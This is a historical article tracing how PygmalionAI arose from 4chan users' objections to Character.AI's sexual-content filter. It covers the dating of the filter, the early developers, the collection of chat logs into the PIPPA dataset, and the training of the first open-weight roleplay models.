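# The origins of PygmalionAI, 2022–2023

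## Character.AI and the dispute over its filter

PygmalionAI is a volunteer project that releases language models for roleplay chat, in which a person and a program write a scene together, each in the voice of a character. Anyone can download and run the models. The project began in late 2022 among users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, many of whom resented Character.AI, a commercial chatbot site, for blocking sexual content.

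### How the site worked

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both came from Google. De Freitas had started the project there that became LaMDA, a conversational model that Google guarded closely. Shazeer had helped develop the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. In an October 2022 Washington Post article, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, they said they had left Google to get the technology into as many hands as possible. Shazeer said, "I love that we're presenting language models in a very raw form."

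The company announced the public beta on Twitter on 16 September 2022, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. Users logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in the first three weeks.

Visitors could talk to characters that other people had made, or make their own by filling in a quick or an advanced form. According to iiab.live's *Character.ai*, a copy of the Wikipedia article from spring 2023, the advanced form let the user write a short description, a long description and a "definition", which was sample dialogue that helped the model portray the character. Each character also had a greeting, its opening line in every new conversation. Text of this kind, which tells a model whom to play, is called a persona. Most personas were brief. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) examined characters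 collected in 2024 and early 2025, when a definition could run to 32,000 characters of text. Only 4% had a definition, and a third had a long description.

The user typed a line and the model answered in character. The user could rate the answer from one to four stars or click an arrow to get a different one. The model could take in only a limited stretch of the conversation. The company doubled that stretch on 5 November 2022, but Fanlore's *CharacterAI*, a page on a wiki about fan culture, still put it at about 20 messages the following spring.

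Any such site runs on a language model, a program that continues a text with words its training makes likely. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; a model with "6B" in its name has about six billion of them. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so hobbyists usually take a base model, a general one that somebody else has trained, and train it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. This is called fine-tuning, and for a roleplay model the chosen text is conversation and roleplay. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters as files that anyone can download and run. Character.AI published no such files, so users could reach its model only through the company's website, and the company could change the replies they received at any time.

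### Dating the filter

Character.AI's filter automatically blocked sexual and some other content in characters' replies. Nobody seems to have recorded the day it went live.

The Washington Post's reporter tried the site in its first weeks and described its guardrails on race and politics at some length, but mentioned none on sexual content. When asked "What is the best race?", the Trump, Satan and Musk characters gave much the same answer about equality and diversity, and a Hitler character had disappeared. Some beta users already disliked these restraints, and one complained of "techno-globalist feel-good doublespeak soup". The first recorded dispute over what the characters would say was therefore about politics. The article is weak evidence that no sexual filter existed then, since the reporter may not have tested for one.

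Fanlore's editors, writing in or around April 2023, say the filter came "shortly after" the launch but give no date. They also report an accusation that the company acted in bad faith by hinting at sexual uses in its early advertising, then adding the filter and publicly opposing such uses. One post they cite, from Reddit on 6 January 2023, is titled "CAI Devs using nsfw keywords to advertise their product". (NSFW, "not safe for work", refers to sexual or otherwise explicit material.) Later that month the company responded to calls for an NSFW toggle, which would let users turn the filter off, and on 25 January a petitioner wrote of "the current NSFW filter", so the filter was clearly running by then. The 4chan volunteers' own complaints show that it was already running in 2022. It was therefore introduced between 16 September and the end of December 2022, and Fanlore's wording suggests the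 earlier part of that period.

A later tightening of the filter is harder to confirm. In a March 2023 Reuters report, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong (2023) wrote that Character.AI had "recently stripped its app of pornographic content" and soon afterwards closed a funding round of more than $200 million. The company had not answered Reuters before publication, but three days later Reuters added a spokesperson's reply that the company "does not, nor have they ever, supported pornographic content on their ...".

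The two accounts can be reconciled. A company can forbid pornography in its terms of service from the start and only later build software to enforce the rule. Users who had written erotic scenes in the meantime would feel that the software had taken something away. This does not explain Tong's use of "recently", which may refer to a stricter setting from early 2023 or, loosely, to the original filter of a few months before. Without a dated notice from the company, it is unclear which Tong meant. If the company did tighten the filter separately, it probably did so between the turn of the year and the middle of March.

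### What users objected to

When the filter caught a reply, the user saw a notice instead. RoboRhythms' blog post *Character AI Filters are Ruining the Fun* reproduces one version: "Sometimes the AI generates a reply that doesn't meet our guidelines." The notice also invited users to report false positives and said these reports would be tracked anonymously. The post is undated, and users in late 2022 may have seen slightly different wording. The quoted wording suggests that the model generated a reply and the site then withheld it.

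That design helps to explain why people who wanted nothing explicit also complained. The filter removed the character's side of the scene, sometimes when the user had written nothing objectionable. Fanlore's editors list kissing and other mild intimacy among the things users saw blocked, while scenes of extreme violence and some fetish material went through. Tong reported, citing the web analytics company Similarweb, that Character.AI got more visitors from Aryion, a site catering to an erotic interest in being swallowed, than from any other site. Fanlore's editors say the filter generally missed that sort of roleplay. These errors would fit a filter that responds to certain words regardless of what the scene is about, since such a filter can easily be too strict and too lax at once.

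Users were still complaining about the filter in mid-2024. One quoted in 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* said it kept interrupting although "I don't even use the site for spicy things". Another user objected that it made dark stories boring. These are individual accounts, and nobody has published a rate of false positives. However, the complaints were consistent over eighteen months, and the company had allowed for false positives in the wording of its notice.

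Users also said that the filter made characters duller, but the evidence for this is much weaker. By spring 2023 they were reporting that characters grew less coherent the longer a chat went on, and many blamed the filter. Fanlore also notes that there was no proof of this and that the developers had never confirmed it. A filter could in principle make characters duller in two ways. If it discards finished replies, the model itself doesn't change, but users see only the replies that pass, which will tend to be tamer. If the company also retrained the model to steer away from sex, the retraining could have made its replies duller in general. The company came close to conceding some dullness in January 2023, when it wrote that it was working on a broader range of characters and that villains "should not always be calm and polite".

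The users were disappointed, but their belief that the filter made characters less coherent remains a guess. A more ordinary explanation is that a model limited to about 20 messages will lose the start of a long scene whether or not its replies are filtered. People who grow attached to a chatbot also make this complaint after all sorts of changes. A user of Replika, a companion app that removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, told Tong that the company had "basically lobotomized" his chatbot. In 2026 a Character.AI user, speaking to 404 Media, used the same word for a replacement model. When Character.AI users complained in 2024 that characters had become interchangeable, the company denied any major change and said some of those users might have been included in a test of small adjustments.

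### The company's reasons

Character.AI mostly responded by restating its rule against pornography. In a January post on Reddit, quoted by the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2023), the company called NSFW "a large umbrella" and said it was "constantly evaluating the boundaries of what we support". But pornography broke the terms of service, it wrote, and "will not be supported at any point in the future". The same sentence appeared in the company's FAQ in February 2023, and a spokesperson repeated it almost word for word to 404 Media in 2024. Some users hoped that enough pressure would produce a filter toggle, but the company did not change its position.

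The company's reasons for that position are less clear from its quotes in the press. When Replika made its change, its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that she felt a need to set safety and ethical standards. Character.AI's reason has to be inferred from what its founders said about their purpose. Shazeer spoke to the Washington Post of "millions of people who are feeling isolated or lonely", and in a blog post of 5 December 2022 he listed what such technology could offer, including education, mentorship and social connection. Erotica would have fitted poorly with those aims. But Shazeer did not argue that every character should be harmless. Asked about the Hitler chatbot, he said the company was working on restrictions, then defended disturbing characters that served a use, such as a suicidal patient for a trainee therapist to practise on. Together with the remark about villains,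 this suggests that the company wanted to be strict about sex and fairly permissive about dark material in general, but that its filter was too imprecise to separate the two.

Two other motives are plausible, though the company's quoted statements mention neither. One is money. Tong reported that many leading venture capitalists avoid pornography for fear of their reputations, and in her account the funding round came soon after the clean-up. But the timing is little evidence of a motive, and Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor, declined to comment. The other is the age of the users. Fortune (2023) described them as skewing young, and according to figures that Lee and Joseph cite, more than half were 24 or under. Their age would have been a strong argument for a filter in 2022, well before the company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025.

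### Petitions and departures

*Make Character.AI Filter free!* (2023), a petition opened on Change.org on 25 January 2023, called the filter too restrictive and asked the company to remove it so that the public could "fully express their creativity without censorship". As of 26 May 2026, it had 2,155 signatures.

Much larger numbers circulated at the time. PiunikaWeb reported in a headline on 14 April 2023 that a petition for an NSFW toggle had nearly 5,000 signatures, and three days later it gave a figure of over 20,000. Petition totals seldom go down, so PiunikaWeb was almost certainly counting a different petition from the one of 25 January, and perhaps two different ones. The demands also differed, since a toggle would have kept the filter for everyone who wanted it. Signatures don't show whether the signers stopped using the site, and people who have already left a service have less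 reason to petition it.

Every available measure of Character.AI's size rose steeply during the dispute, so "exodus" is the wrong word for what followed. No one appears to have counted the users who left over the filter in 2022 and 2023. Tong reported 65 million visits for January 2023, the month of the Reddit statement and the petition, up from fewer than 10,000 several months earlier. By April, PiunikaWeb was reporting more than 100 million visits a month. That July, Fortune reported more than 2.5 million downloads of the company's app, compared with under a million for Chai, the rival that PiunikaWeb had named as a refuge for people who wanted no filter. The Decoder later reported more than 200 million visits a month. Lee and Joseph, citing the New York Times, write that the site had over 20 million monthly users in October 2024.

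The visit figures rule out a departure large enough to slow the site's growth, but they don't show that few people left. They count visits rather than people, and newcomers were arriving so much faster than users could have been leaving that the loss of several thousand early enthusiasts in December 2022 would not have been visible in the total.

Many dissatisfied users also stayed. The developers would not allow discussion of the filter on the official Reddit forum, so users set up two unofficial ones. The people who posted there were still chatting with Character.AI's characters in April 2023. Others said that month that they would pay for a subscription to an unfiltered version.

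Building a replacement for Character.AI was much harder than signing a petition or downloading Chai. Even in 2024, 404 Media found that sites for home-made characters had a higher technical barrier to entry than Character.AI. In late 2022 the volunteers had to find a base model, gather text for fine-tuning and get the result to run, which suggests they were a small group with unusual skills. They could take part without giving up Character.AI, and some of them had good reason to keep their accounts because the conversations they wanted for training were on its servers.

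## The forum threads, the founders and their aims

PygmalionAI grew out of two recurring 4chan threads. One was /wAIfu/, on /vt/, the board for virtual YouTubers, who perform as animated characters. The thread's name combines "AI" and "waifu", fan slang for a fictional woman someone is devoted to. The other was /aicg/, short for "AI chatbot general", on the technology board /g/.

### How the threads worked

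A 4chan board holds a limited number of threads. A new post moves its thread back to the top, but only until the thread reaches a certain number of posts. After that the thread sinks and the site soon deletes it. To keep a subject going, somebody opens a new thread under the same title, usually pasting in the same links. Posters need no account and most leave the name field empty, so nobody can tell whether the same person wrote two posts in different threads.

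*Organized ideas and general information about the thread* (2023), an anonymous participant's mock history from 23 January 2023, portrays /wAIfu/ as a cold, unhappy country whose inhabitants wear masks. A few let the mask slip, become known to everyone and end up "either loved or hated". Outsiders wander in and stay. Most people there are so attached to their characters that a little teasing can enrage them. Although it is a joke, the history clearly describes a place with regulars whom others recognised, which makes it easier to see how strangers on an anonymous board could start a software project together.

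Much of the surviving record is on other sites, especially Rentry, where anyone can publish a page of text without an account. Rentry shows when a page was created and when it was last edited, but not the versions in between. The creation date is a good guide to when somebody started the page, but the wording may date from as late as the last edit.

### The do-it-yourself page

The oldest dated trace of the volunteers is */wAIfu/ DIY AI Resources*, a Rentry page created on 11 October 2022, 25 days after Character.AI announced its public beta. It opens, "If no one will do it for us, we will do it ourselves." Most of the rest is a reading list that starts with short videos on how machines learn, then covers Python, linear algebra and statistics before deep learning, so the compilers evidently expected some readers who had never programmed.

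They also warned that anyone experimenting with larger models would need at least one $15,000 graphics processor or would have to rent computing power. Hivemind, a program on their list, was meant to avoid this expense by letting many people train a single model together. They also linked to an unfinished open reconstruction of LaMDA, the Google model that had grown out of De Freitas's earlier work, and noted that its programmer seemed to have abandoned it.

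The October date doesn't establish that the do-it-yourself effort came before the filter. The compilers kept adding material until 20 April 2023, including research papers from February and March 2023 and a link to Pygmalion, so the opening line could be original or six months younger. An early copy of the page or an archived thread from that October might show how old the line is, but neither is readily available. Even if the line does date from October, the order of events would remain uncertain because nobody recorded the day the filter went live.

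The slogan is also vaguer than it looks. Its complaint that nobody is providing something fits equally well with people whose scenes a filter had interrupted, people who wanted a character that no company could alter or take away, and people who disliked the site's political guardrails.

The volunteers' resentment of the filter is easier to date in January. In the mock history, Character.AI's developers hand out magical characters as a ruse to test a curse called "The Filter" on the inhabitants. The writer created and last edited the page on 23 January 2023, so it is the earliest of these complaints whose wording can be securely dated. The page alone shows only that the filter was running by then, so the evidence that it started in 2022 still comes mainly from Fanlore.

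People on /wAIfu/ were probably gathering material for their own chatbot within a month of the beta, and the filter may or may not have prompted them. The filter is much more likely to have prompted the work that produced Pygmalion. The first dated traces of that work are from December.

### December 2022

Code repositories are better records than forum threads because they log every saved change, called a commit, with a name and a time. The first commit in the project's surviving code is from 17 December 2022, when 11b began publishing programs for preparing training text and fine-tuning a model on it (*11b's /wAIfu/ Toolbox*, 2022). The description reads "Code for the /wAIfu/ Collective project."

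Three days later another developer, TearGosling, opened the repository for PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-350m* (2022) on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models, and added files the same day with the note "Upload main model (test)". On 21 December the volunteers created the *Pygmalion Guide and FAQ* on Rentry. That day 11b also tidied the instructions for the userscript, the browser program that saved users' Character.AI chats, and two days later added links for contributing logs. On Christmas Day 11b made the first commit for a larger model, PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-1.3b* (2022).

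The repository for a second model appeared eight days after the first public code. Three days would have been very little time to write the tools, build a dataset, fine-tune a model and upload it, so the work had probably started some time before 17 December. 11b may have written much of the code before the first commit.

The developers set up a server on Matrix, an open chat network where, unlike on 4chan, people have accounts and can read old messages. The toolbox's introduction did not mention the server on 25 December, but in a later, undated version 11b told readers to join it "for more frequent updates". By 8 February 2023 the server was familiar enough that the anonymous *DIY - Virtual Waifu* (2023) called the developers "matrixbros". The server therefore probably opened around the turn of the year, though the developers could have used it for some time before advertising it.

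Some people on /wAIfu/ were unhappy about having the Matrix room as a second meeting place. The do-it-yourself page gave the room's address but told readers, with an insult, not to treat it as a replacement for the thread. The two seem to have served different people. The February writer suggested that anyone without the skills to join the "matrixbros" could help by sharing chat logs, and the guide told people they could "scream at us" on either 4chan thread and somebody would probably pass the message on.

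The project's names changed gradually over the same weeks. The toolbox belonged to the "/wAIfu/ Collective", and the Matrix room's address used the name "waifu-ai-collaboration-hub". Pygmalion seems to have begun as the name of the model. The do-it-yourself page, for instance, introduced it as "/wAIfu/'s very own chatbot". PygmalionAI's *Project Roadmap*, an undated text that is consistent with an edit 11b made on 23 December, gives the Hugging Face account as "Pygmalion-AI". A later roadmap, from after the release of the 1.3B model, still has the hyphen. By August 2023 the developers were writing PygmalionAI as one word and using it for the organisation and the community around it. They do not seem to have explained in writing why they chose the name.

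The older names on the early code and the chat room all point to /wAIfu/, the /vt/ thread, as the project's origin. The guide credits people from both /vt/ and /g/, but its wording can only be dated to its last edit, on 5 July 2023. People from /g/ may well have been involved from the start, but the evidence for the /vt/ thread is stronger.

### The developers

None of the early developers seems to have claimed the title of founder, but their documented work can be matched to pseudonyms and approximate dates.

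The best documented figure is 11b, whose Hugging Face profile also gives the longer name 0x000011b. The introduction to the toolbox refers to "all the code I've written". In April 2023, 11b joined *Training dataset?*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by sweetamino, as the project's "main developer" and said he had written the userscript. In *PIPPA*, the paper that accompanied the public release of some of the chat logs, his colleagues Gosling and Dale (2023) thank 0x000011b for the userscript and for his broader part in developing the models. 11b probably started the programming, but the first commit cannot show who first had the idea.

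11b was still answering questions on 23 April 2023 but later left. In PygmalionAI's *Introducing Pygmalion 2*, the remaining team wrote that he had taken a leave of absence for personal reasons "a few months ago", and further down that he "has left". They called him "the most capable person we had on the team". The announcement is undated, but it also introduces a model called Mythalion, which Featherless' *PygmalionAI/mythalion-13b* (2023), a hosting company's listing, dates to 5 September 2023. He therefore left between late April and the end of that summer, more likely in the first half of that period.

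TearGosling was involved by 20 December 2022, when the 350M model was uploaded, but the commit history does not establish who trained it. By April 2023 TearGosling was answering users' questions about the dataset on the project's behalf, and the September announcement lists TearGosling as one of two lead developers.

The other lead developer was AlpinDale, whose arrival is much harder to date. AlpinDale published a test version of the smallest model, *pygmalion-350m*, fine-tuned on only 2.4 megabytes of text. The test is undated and doesn't establish membership, since the weights were public and anyone could have fine-tuned them. A discussion opened by Bitsy, *Any plans for higher parameter models?*, is a clearer sign. A user had asked for a model with 13 billion parameters, and 11b had replied that he lacked the computing power. AlpinDale eventually closed the thread "because we finally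 have 13B models". That message is also undated, but the guide listed a 13B model as one of the project's flagships by July 2023, and AlpinDale co-wrote the dataset paper that August. AlpinDale may have been on 4chan or Matrix from the beginning, but the dated evidence of membership is all from 2023, which is thin support for calling AlpinDale a founder.

A record like this overrepresents people who signed their work. The roadmap uses "we" throughout, and its later version thanks several users who had tried the 1.3B model and reported its faults. Some of the people who argued over the plan in the threads, tested models or donated conversations may have mattered as much as those who committed code, but they cannot be identified.

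### What they wanted

The developers described their purpose differently depending on where they were writing. In the guide, which was addressed to other 4chan users and full of the board's insults, they described themselves as people "deprived of freedom by other chatbot services" who came together to build their own. They emphasized this grievance far more than the technology. They did not specify which freedom they had lost. Given the mock history and the wider dispute over Character.AI, they almost certainly meant freedom from the filter, but the word could also cover freedom from political guardrails or from a company's power to change its model.

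After "an intro for dummies" on how language models work, PygmalionAI's roadmap gives the main objective as collecting as much good data as possible and fine-tuning the biggest model the volunteers could manage. They would then play with the results and "debate and decide how to move forward". They wanted a big model because bigger models were better, but these also needed far more hardware, with requirements ranging from a single ordinary graphics card to hundreds of specialised ones. It is a hobbyist's plan, with no grievances and no deadline. The later *Project Roadmap* adds that the volunteers were considering having users rate the model's replies, and joining forces with other communities to do it.

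Gosling and Dale, writing for researchers, describe the project as an initiative "to develop conversational models that are accessible to all", run by role-play enthusiasts. They do not mention 4chan or the filter when they explain how the dataset came together. Yinhe Zheng, an academic, had helped them revise the paper, which may account for some of the polish, and by then the project also had a reputation to protect.

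Audience explains the differences between these texts better than the passage of time does. The dates don't really show angry forum users growing respectable, since the roadmap, the calmest of the three, is probably the earliest in its present wording, and the guide still had its insults in July 2023, a month before the paper. The developers also continued to dislike restrictions. In the September announcement, they complained that some of their own recent models tended to avoid playing certain scenes because of badly cleaned training data, and wrote that "obviously, this had to go".

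The aims also support each other in practice. Anyone with the hardware can run a model with open weights, and no company can later add a filter to a user's copy. The February writer made a similar case for open models, saying that they were far more limited than Character.AI's but gave the user more freedom.

11b gave the fullest statement of principle in the April 2023 discussion, when some users accused the project of hoarding its data. He replied that everyone worked unpaid in their spare time while several companies charged people to use the results, and that a team afraid of competition would have put restrictive licences on everything. He also ruled out OPT, a family of models from Meta, because he considered its licence too restrictive for "the project's ideals of open and freely usable models".

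Yet the volunteers had built their first model on OPT, and in the December roadmap they planned to use it for the next one too. Either the ideal took shape later or, in the first weeks, they cared more about getting a model running. The 1.3B model that 11b began uploading on 25 December used a different base, but he does not seem to have said at the time whether the licence was the reason.

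## Collecting chat logs and training the first models

The volunteers had no access to Character.AI's model, so they tried to make a much smaller model imitate people's conversations with Character.AI's. In the introduction to the toolbox, 11b described the work as a loop of building a dataset, fine-tuning a base model on it, playing with the result, finding out what was wrong with it and adjusting the dataset. They expected to keep changing the dataset, which is why they put so much effort into finding good conversations.

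### From raw text to a training file

For each raw dataset, the toolbox has a short piece of code that fetches the data, for instance by downloading an archive, unpacking it and reading a file inside. Programs that 11b called modules then turn the data into plain text of the kind the finished model should write. He based them heavily on the papers behind LaMDA and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. A final script joins all the modules' output into one file for fine-tuning. It names the file after the version of the code and the settings that produced it, so the developers could trace a change in a model back to a change in its data.

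11b illustrated the result with LIGHT, a research corpus in which people recruited online play characters in a fantasy text game. His sample opens with a description of a castle watchtower. A court wizard and a soldier then talk about the night's visitors, quarrel and fight, with their gestures written between asterisks. Character.AI's users often wrote actions in the same way, so LIGHT at least had the right format. Gosling and Dale later judged such datasets too closely tied to particular settings. They also objected that collections of everyday small talk often had no personas and that film dialogue depended on things the audience could see.

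On 24 December 2022, 11b fixed a bug in the toolbox that had swapped the labels on the human's and the character's messages. A model fine-tuned on such text would learn to write the human's side of the conversation instead of the character's.

### Saving the chats

Character.AI's own conversations were the obvious source of training data, and users could already see theirs on screen. 11b's userscript saved a user's chats from the website as anonymised files, which the user then uploaded to a site the volunteers had set up to collect them.

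*Training data*, a Rentry page by an anonymous volunteer from 11 January 2023, explains the procedure and describes the text the project needed as "anything that looks like you'd want the models to spew out". It also lists anime subtitles, which somebody on /aicg/ had suggested, and the scripts of visual novels, which are games told mainly through text. These took more work than Character.AI logs, which already had a speaker label on every message. Subtitle files often don't identify who is speaking, so somebody would have had to add the names by hand.

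According to Gosling and Dale, the userscript also collected each character's persona: the description and greeting, the categories its creator had chosen and, where there was one, the definition with its sample dialogue. The volunteers wanted a model that would play whatever character a user described. With the personas, they could train it on many descriptions, each followed by a conversation in which Character.AI's model was meant to play that character.

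### The published dataset

In August 2023 the project published some of the logs as PIPPA, short for "Personal Interaction Pairs between People and AI". Gosling and Dale write that collection began in December 2022, and they count 25,940 conversations with 1,254 personas.

They also report 1,049,015 "dialogue sessions", but these are individual messages. Their abstract refers to more than a million "utterances", and dividing the total by the number of conversations gives about 40, which matches the average conversation length they report.

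A few very long chats raised the mean conversation length to 40.41 turns, but the median was only 10. The longest chat had 11,491 turns, about 1% of all the messages in the dataset. In most of the others, someone tried a character and soon stopped.

The characters generally wrote longer messages than the humans. Anime, fantasy and action were the most common categories, which Gosling and Dale attributed to the tastes of their own community. PIPPA therefore poorly represents how Character.AI's users as a whole used the service.

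PIPPA also differs from the text used to train the first models. The project kept collecting logs after training them, and PIPPA contains only conversations that contributors had allowed the project to publish. The early training files also included material from other sources.

### The first four models

The developers published four models in less than three weeks, each larger than the last. The table gives the date of each model's first commit. A token is a word or part of one, and a step is one round of adjustments to the model's parameters.

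| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning text | Training run | Hardware | First commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | OPT-350M | 273KB | Under an hour | One 6GB GPU | 20 December 2022 |
| 1.3B | Pythia 1.3B | 56MB | 11.4 million tokens, 5,440 steps, just under 21 hours | One 24GB GPU | 25 December 2022 |
| 2.7B | GPT-Neo 2.7B, through ConvoGPT | 56MB | About 48.5 million tokens, about 5,000 steps | Four A40 GPUs | 5 January 2023 |
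| 6B | GPT-J 6B, through ConvoGPT | 56MB | About 48.5 million tokens, about 5,000 steps | Four A40 GPUs | 7 January 2023 |

The 350M model was mainly a trial of the tools. The developers had gathered about 50MB of dialogue, but in early runs the model stopped improving after training on 7% of the text, so they cut the dataset to 273KB, about 0.5% of its original size. They did not explain why they cut it so far, and a model fine-tuned on so little text probably learned the form of a roleplay chat and not much else. But they had shown that they could fine-tune a model on a graphics card with 6GB of memory, which they found "much easier than expected".

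For the 1.3B model, PygmalionAI switched from Meta's OPT to Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. This model was also the first for which PygmalionAI reported using Character.AI logs. Its release date is slightly uncertain because the first commit is dated 25 December but includes records of training runs on 26 and 27 December. 11b therefore cannot have uploaded the finished model before the 27th, unless the clock on the training machine was wrong.

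That run used a single 24GB card, which a well-equipped hobbyist could own. Memory was still tight, so 11b relied on ColossalAI, a library that reduces the memory needed for training. He had adapted its example code because it did not save partly trained models or record a run's progress.

The January models needed more expensive equipment. PygmalionAI's model descriptions, *Pygmalion 2.7B* and *Pygmalion 6B*, both list four A40s, data-centre cards with 48GB of memory each. The developers also changed their starting point. They fine-tuned versions of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J that a volunteer known as hakurei had already trained further and published as ConvoGPT. Some of the finished models' abilities may therefore have come from ConvoGPT, and the published figures cover only the training that the Pygmalion developers added.

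The reported data size is 56MB for all three larger models, so the developers probably used the same dataset each time. At roughly four characters per token, 56MB is about 14 million tokens. The 1.3B run would then have covered most of the text once, and the 2.7B and 6B runs would have covered it three or four times. Any improvement in the later models could have come from this extra training, from ConvoGPT or from their greater size.

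PygmalionAI described the 56MB only as a mixture of real and partly machine-generated conversations. In February 2023 the anonymous *DIY* listed the ingredients of the 6B model as SODA (a set of machine-written everyday dialogues), LIGHT, Character.AI logs and "other stuff". Neither source gives the proportions.

The 6B model also changed after its release. PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-6b* (2023) shows 11b making the first commit on 7 January, and TearGosling later replaced the main files with the result of "experiment 2", described in a training logbook dated 11 January. Nobody updated the model's description at that point, so its training figures may apply only to the original upload. PygmalionAI's *Commit History* (2023) lists further experiments, up to a seventh in a logbook dated 3 March, so people who wrote about "Pygmalion 6B" that winter may not all have been using the same version.

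### What the model reads

A fine-tuned model still only continues text. To get a reply in character, a program has to give it text that ends where the character should speak. PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 6B* describes the format, and a saved chat from PIPPA shows how it works. The character is "The Winter RPG", a game set in a frozen world after a war. Somebody uploaded this chat on 27 January 2023, so it was not in the data for the first 6B release.

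The text begins with the character's name and the word "Persona", followed by a few sentences about the ruined world and the part the model should play. A fixed separator then marks the end of the description and the start of the dialogue. The conversation so far comes next, with a speaker's name and a colon before each message. In the game's greeting, the player is outside in the snow, hungry and carrying a knife, within sight of a smoking campsite. The user replies, under the label "You", that they cautiously approach the campfire. The last line contains only the character's name and a colon, and the model writes what comes next.

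In the saved chat, Character.AI's model described two men and a woman lying cold and weak beside the fire, then gave the player a choice. If the developers used this chat for fine-tuning, the training program would adjust Pygmalion's parameters to make that reply more likely. When somebody later plays the same game with Pygmalion, the model has to generate its own reply because it has no recorded one to follow.

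The separator was new with the 2.7B and 6B models. In the 1.3B model's format, the dialogue follows the persona directly. PygmalionAI also advised users to put any sample conversations at the start of the history, to make the model less likely to treat them as events in the current scene.

The developers supplied a notebook, a document of ready-made code that runs in a browser, so users didn't have to type all this themselves. The notebook assembled the text and extracted the reply. The output needed some cleaning up because a model that continues a script may also write the user's next line.

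### Complaints and ratings

The best documented complaint about the early models is repetition. PygmalionAI reported that the 1.3B model could get stuck repeating a phrase or a whole sentence, and blamed similar repetition in the training data. That is plausible, but small language models often repeat themselves whatever text they are trained on, so cleaning the data might not have fixed the problem. The roadmap mentions "several shortcomings" that users had reported, but doesn't list them.

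The developers planned to rework the data and train a better 1.3B model before going further. But they released the 2.7B and 6B models within days, apparently without an improved 1.3B model in between. They wrote that they hadn't yet used the 6B model enough to list its faults. So, at least during these weeks, they followed the cycle of testing and correction less closely than 11b's outline suggests.

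Their more ambitious plan for feedback was to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate a reply. They would do this once they had a decent 1.3B model, using ratings they hoped to collect from users, and then adjust the chat model so that its replies scored higher. OpenAI had used a similar method for ChatGPT. The method could have corrected faults that are hard to remove by editing a dataset, such as dull but grammatical replies, but it would have required many ratings and more computing power.

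There is no sign that the volunteers carried out this plan. The descriptions of the 2.7B and 6B models mention only fine-tuning on dialogue. In September 2023, PygmalionAI described sending candidate models to testers and revising them based on the feedback, again without a reward model. The team had a reason to keep using human testers, since some versions with better benchmark results had turned out to be worse at roleplay. The volunteers may have tried the reward method without reporting it, but it probably played no part in the early releases.

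### Consent, explicit material and the terms of service

People had often thought of the conversations in the logs as private. *Training data*, written by a volunteer, anticipated that this would worry contributors and referred them to a longer guide "especially for the privacy/intimacy stuff". The anonymising step could replace a user's name with a placeholder, but people also mention their jobs, home towns and friends in their chats.

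Gosling and Dale write that contributors chose to submit their logs and could keep them out of the public release. Before publication, the developers scanned the text for personal details and removed or altered what they found. They considered this a moral duty, though they acknowledged that some details might remain. These were sensible precautions for an unpaid project. The account of consent is less clear, because Gosling and Dale write both that users could "opt out" and that they had "explicitly granted permission". Someone who overlooks an opt-out has not explicitly granted permission, so whether contributors did so depends largely on how the upload form worked.

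The opt-out also applied only to publication, so the developers could presumably still train models on logs they did not publish. Contributors could give permission only for their own writing, but many Character.AI users talked to characters that somebody else had written, and the userscript copied those characters' descriptions too. Gosling and Dale do not mention asking the creators for permission.

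The developers also did not check everything they received. Gosling and Dale accept that PIPPA may contain "unsuitable or inappropriate material", which they attribute to the collection's scale and anonymous contributors. For the models themselves, the project relied on warning users that they were unsuitable for minors and would produce X-rated text in some circumstances, but this did nothing about the logs used to train them. Character.AI's users were generally young, and Gosling and Dale mention no check on contributors' ages. Some of the sexual material could therefore have come from minors, although there is no evidence that it did.

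Whether the collection broke Character.AI's terms of service is unresolved. The answer depends on what the terms in force in December 2022 allowed users to do with the characters' replies, not on the company's often-repeated ban on pornography. Gosling and Dale do not discuss the terms, and the developers do not seem to have answered the objection elsewhere. If the terms did forbid this use, the users who saved the chats would have broken their agreement with the company, but the project had written the tool and asked them to use it. Changes to the website eventually broke the userscript, though Gosling and Dale do not suggest that Character.AI made them to block it.

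### Learning from filtered replies

The project was meant to escape Character.AI's filter, but users could save only the replies that had passed it. A model fine-tuned on the logs would therefore learn from a tamer set of replies than Character.AI's model had generated. It would also pick up any reluctance that the company had trained into its own model.

By the developers' own reasoning, this should have mattered. They wrote in the September 2023 announcement, "If the data shows moral alignment, the model shows moral alignment." They were writing about their later, more reluctant models, but the same reasoning would apply to the early ones.

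The filter's effect on the early models can't have been overwhelming, since PygmalionAI warned that these models would write explicit scenes. The filter acted on the characters' replies, so users could be as explicit as they liked in their own messages. The developers also had sexual material from other sources, and had included some in the 350M model's training data before they reported using any Character.AI logs. By September 2023, according to the developers, the community considered the 6B model the one with the most "soul", which people would be unlikely to say of a model they found prudish. The logs may still have made it more hesitant.

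Nobody seems to have measured this. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on the Character.AI logs and one on unfiltered roleplay of similar length and quality, then compare their replies to the same prompts. Comparing chats from before and after the filter would be harder because Character.AI did not supply the dates of the conversations, so the developers could record only when they received each log.

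## From hobby project to organisation

Anyone could download the 6B model in January 2023, but few people had a computer that could run it well. At the usual precision each parameter takes up two bytes, so the model alone fills about 12GB of a graphics card's memory, and the conversation needs some as well. In early March 2023 Alpin, in *Pygmalion Guide*, recommended a card with 16GB and listed only five consumer models from Nvidia that had enough. (Alpin is the developer also known as AlpinDale.)

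### Running the model on other people's hardware

For people with phones or ordinary PCs, Alpin recommended Google Colab, which runs code on Google's computers and has a free tier. Alpin listed four prepared notebooks that users could run in a browser to chat with the model through a web page. Free sessions had quotas, and Google asked for a captcha if the user left the page idle for more than 20 minutes. The model could take in only 1,450 tokens of text at once on Colab's graphics processors. Google's own chips allowed the full 2,048 but were rarely available.

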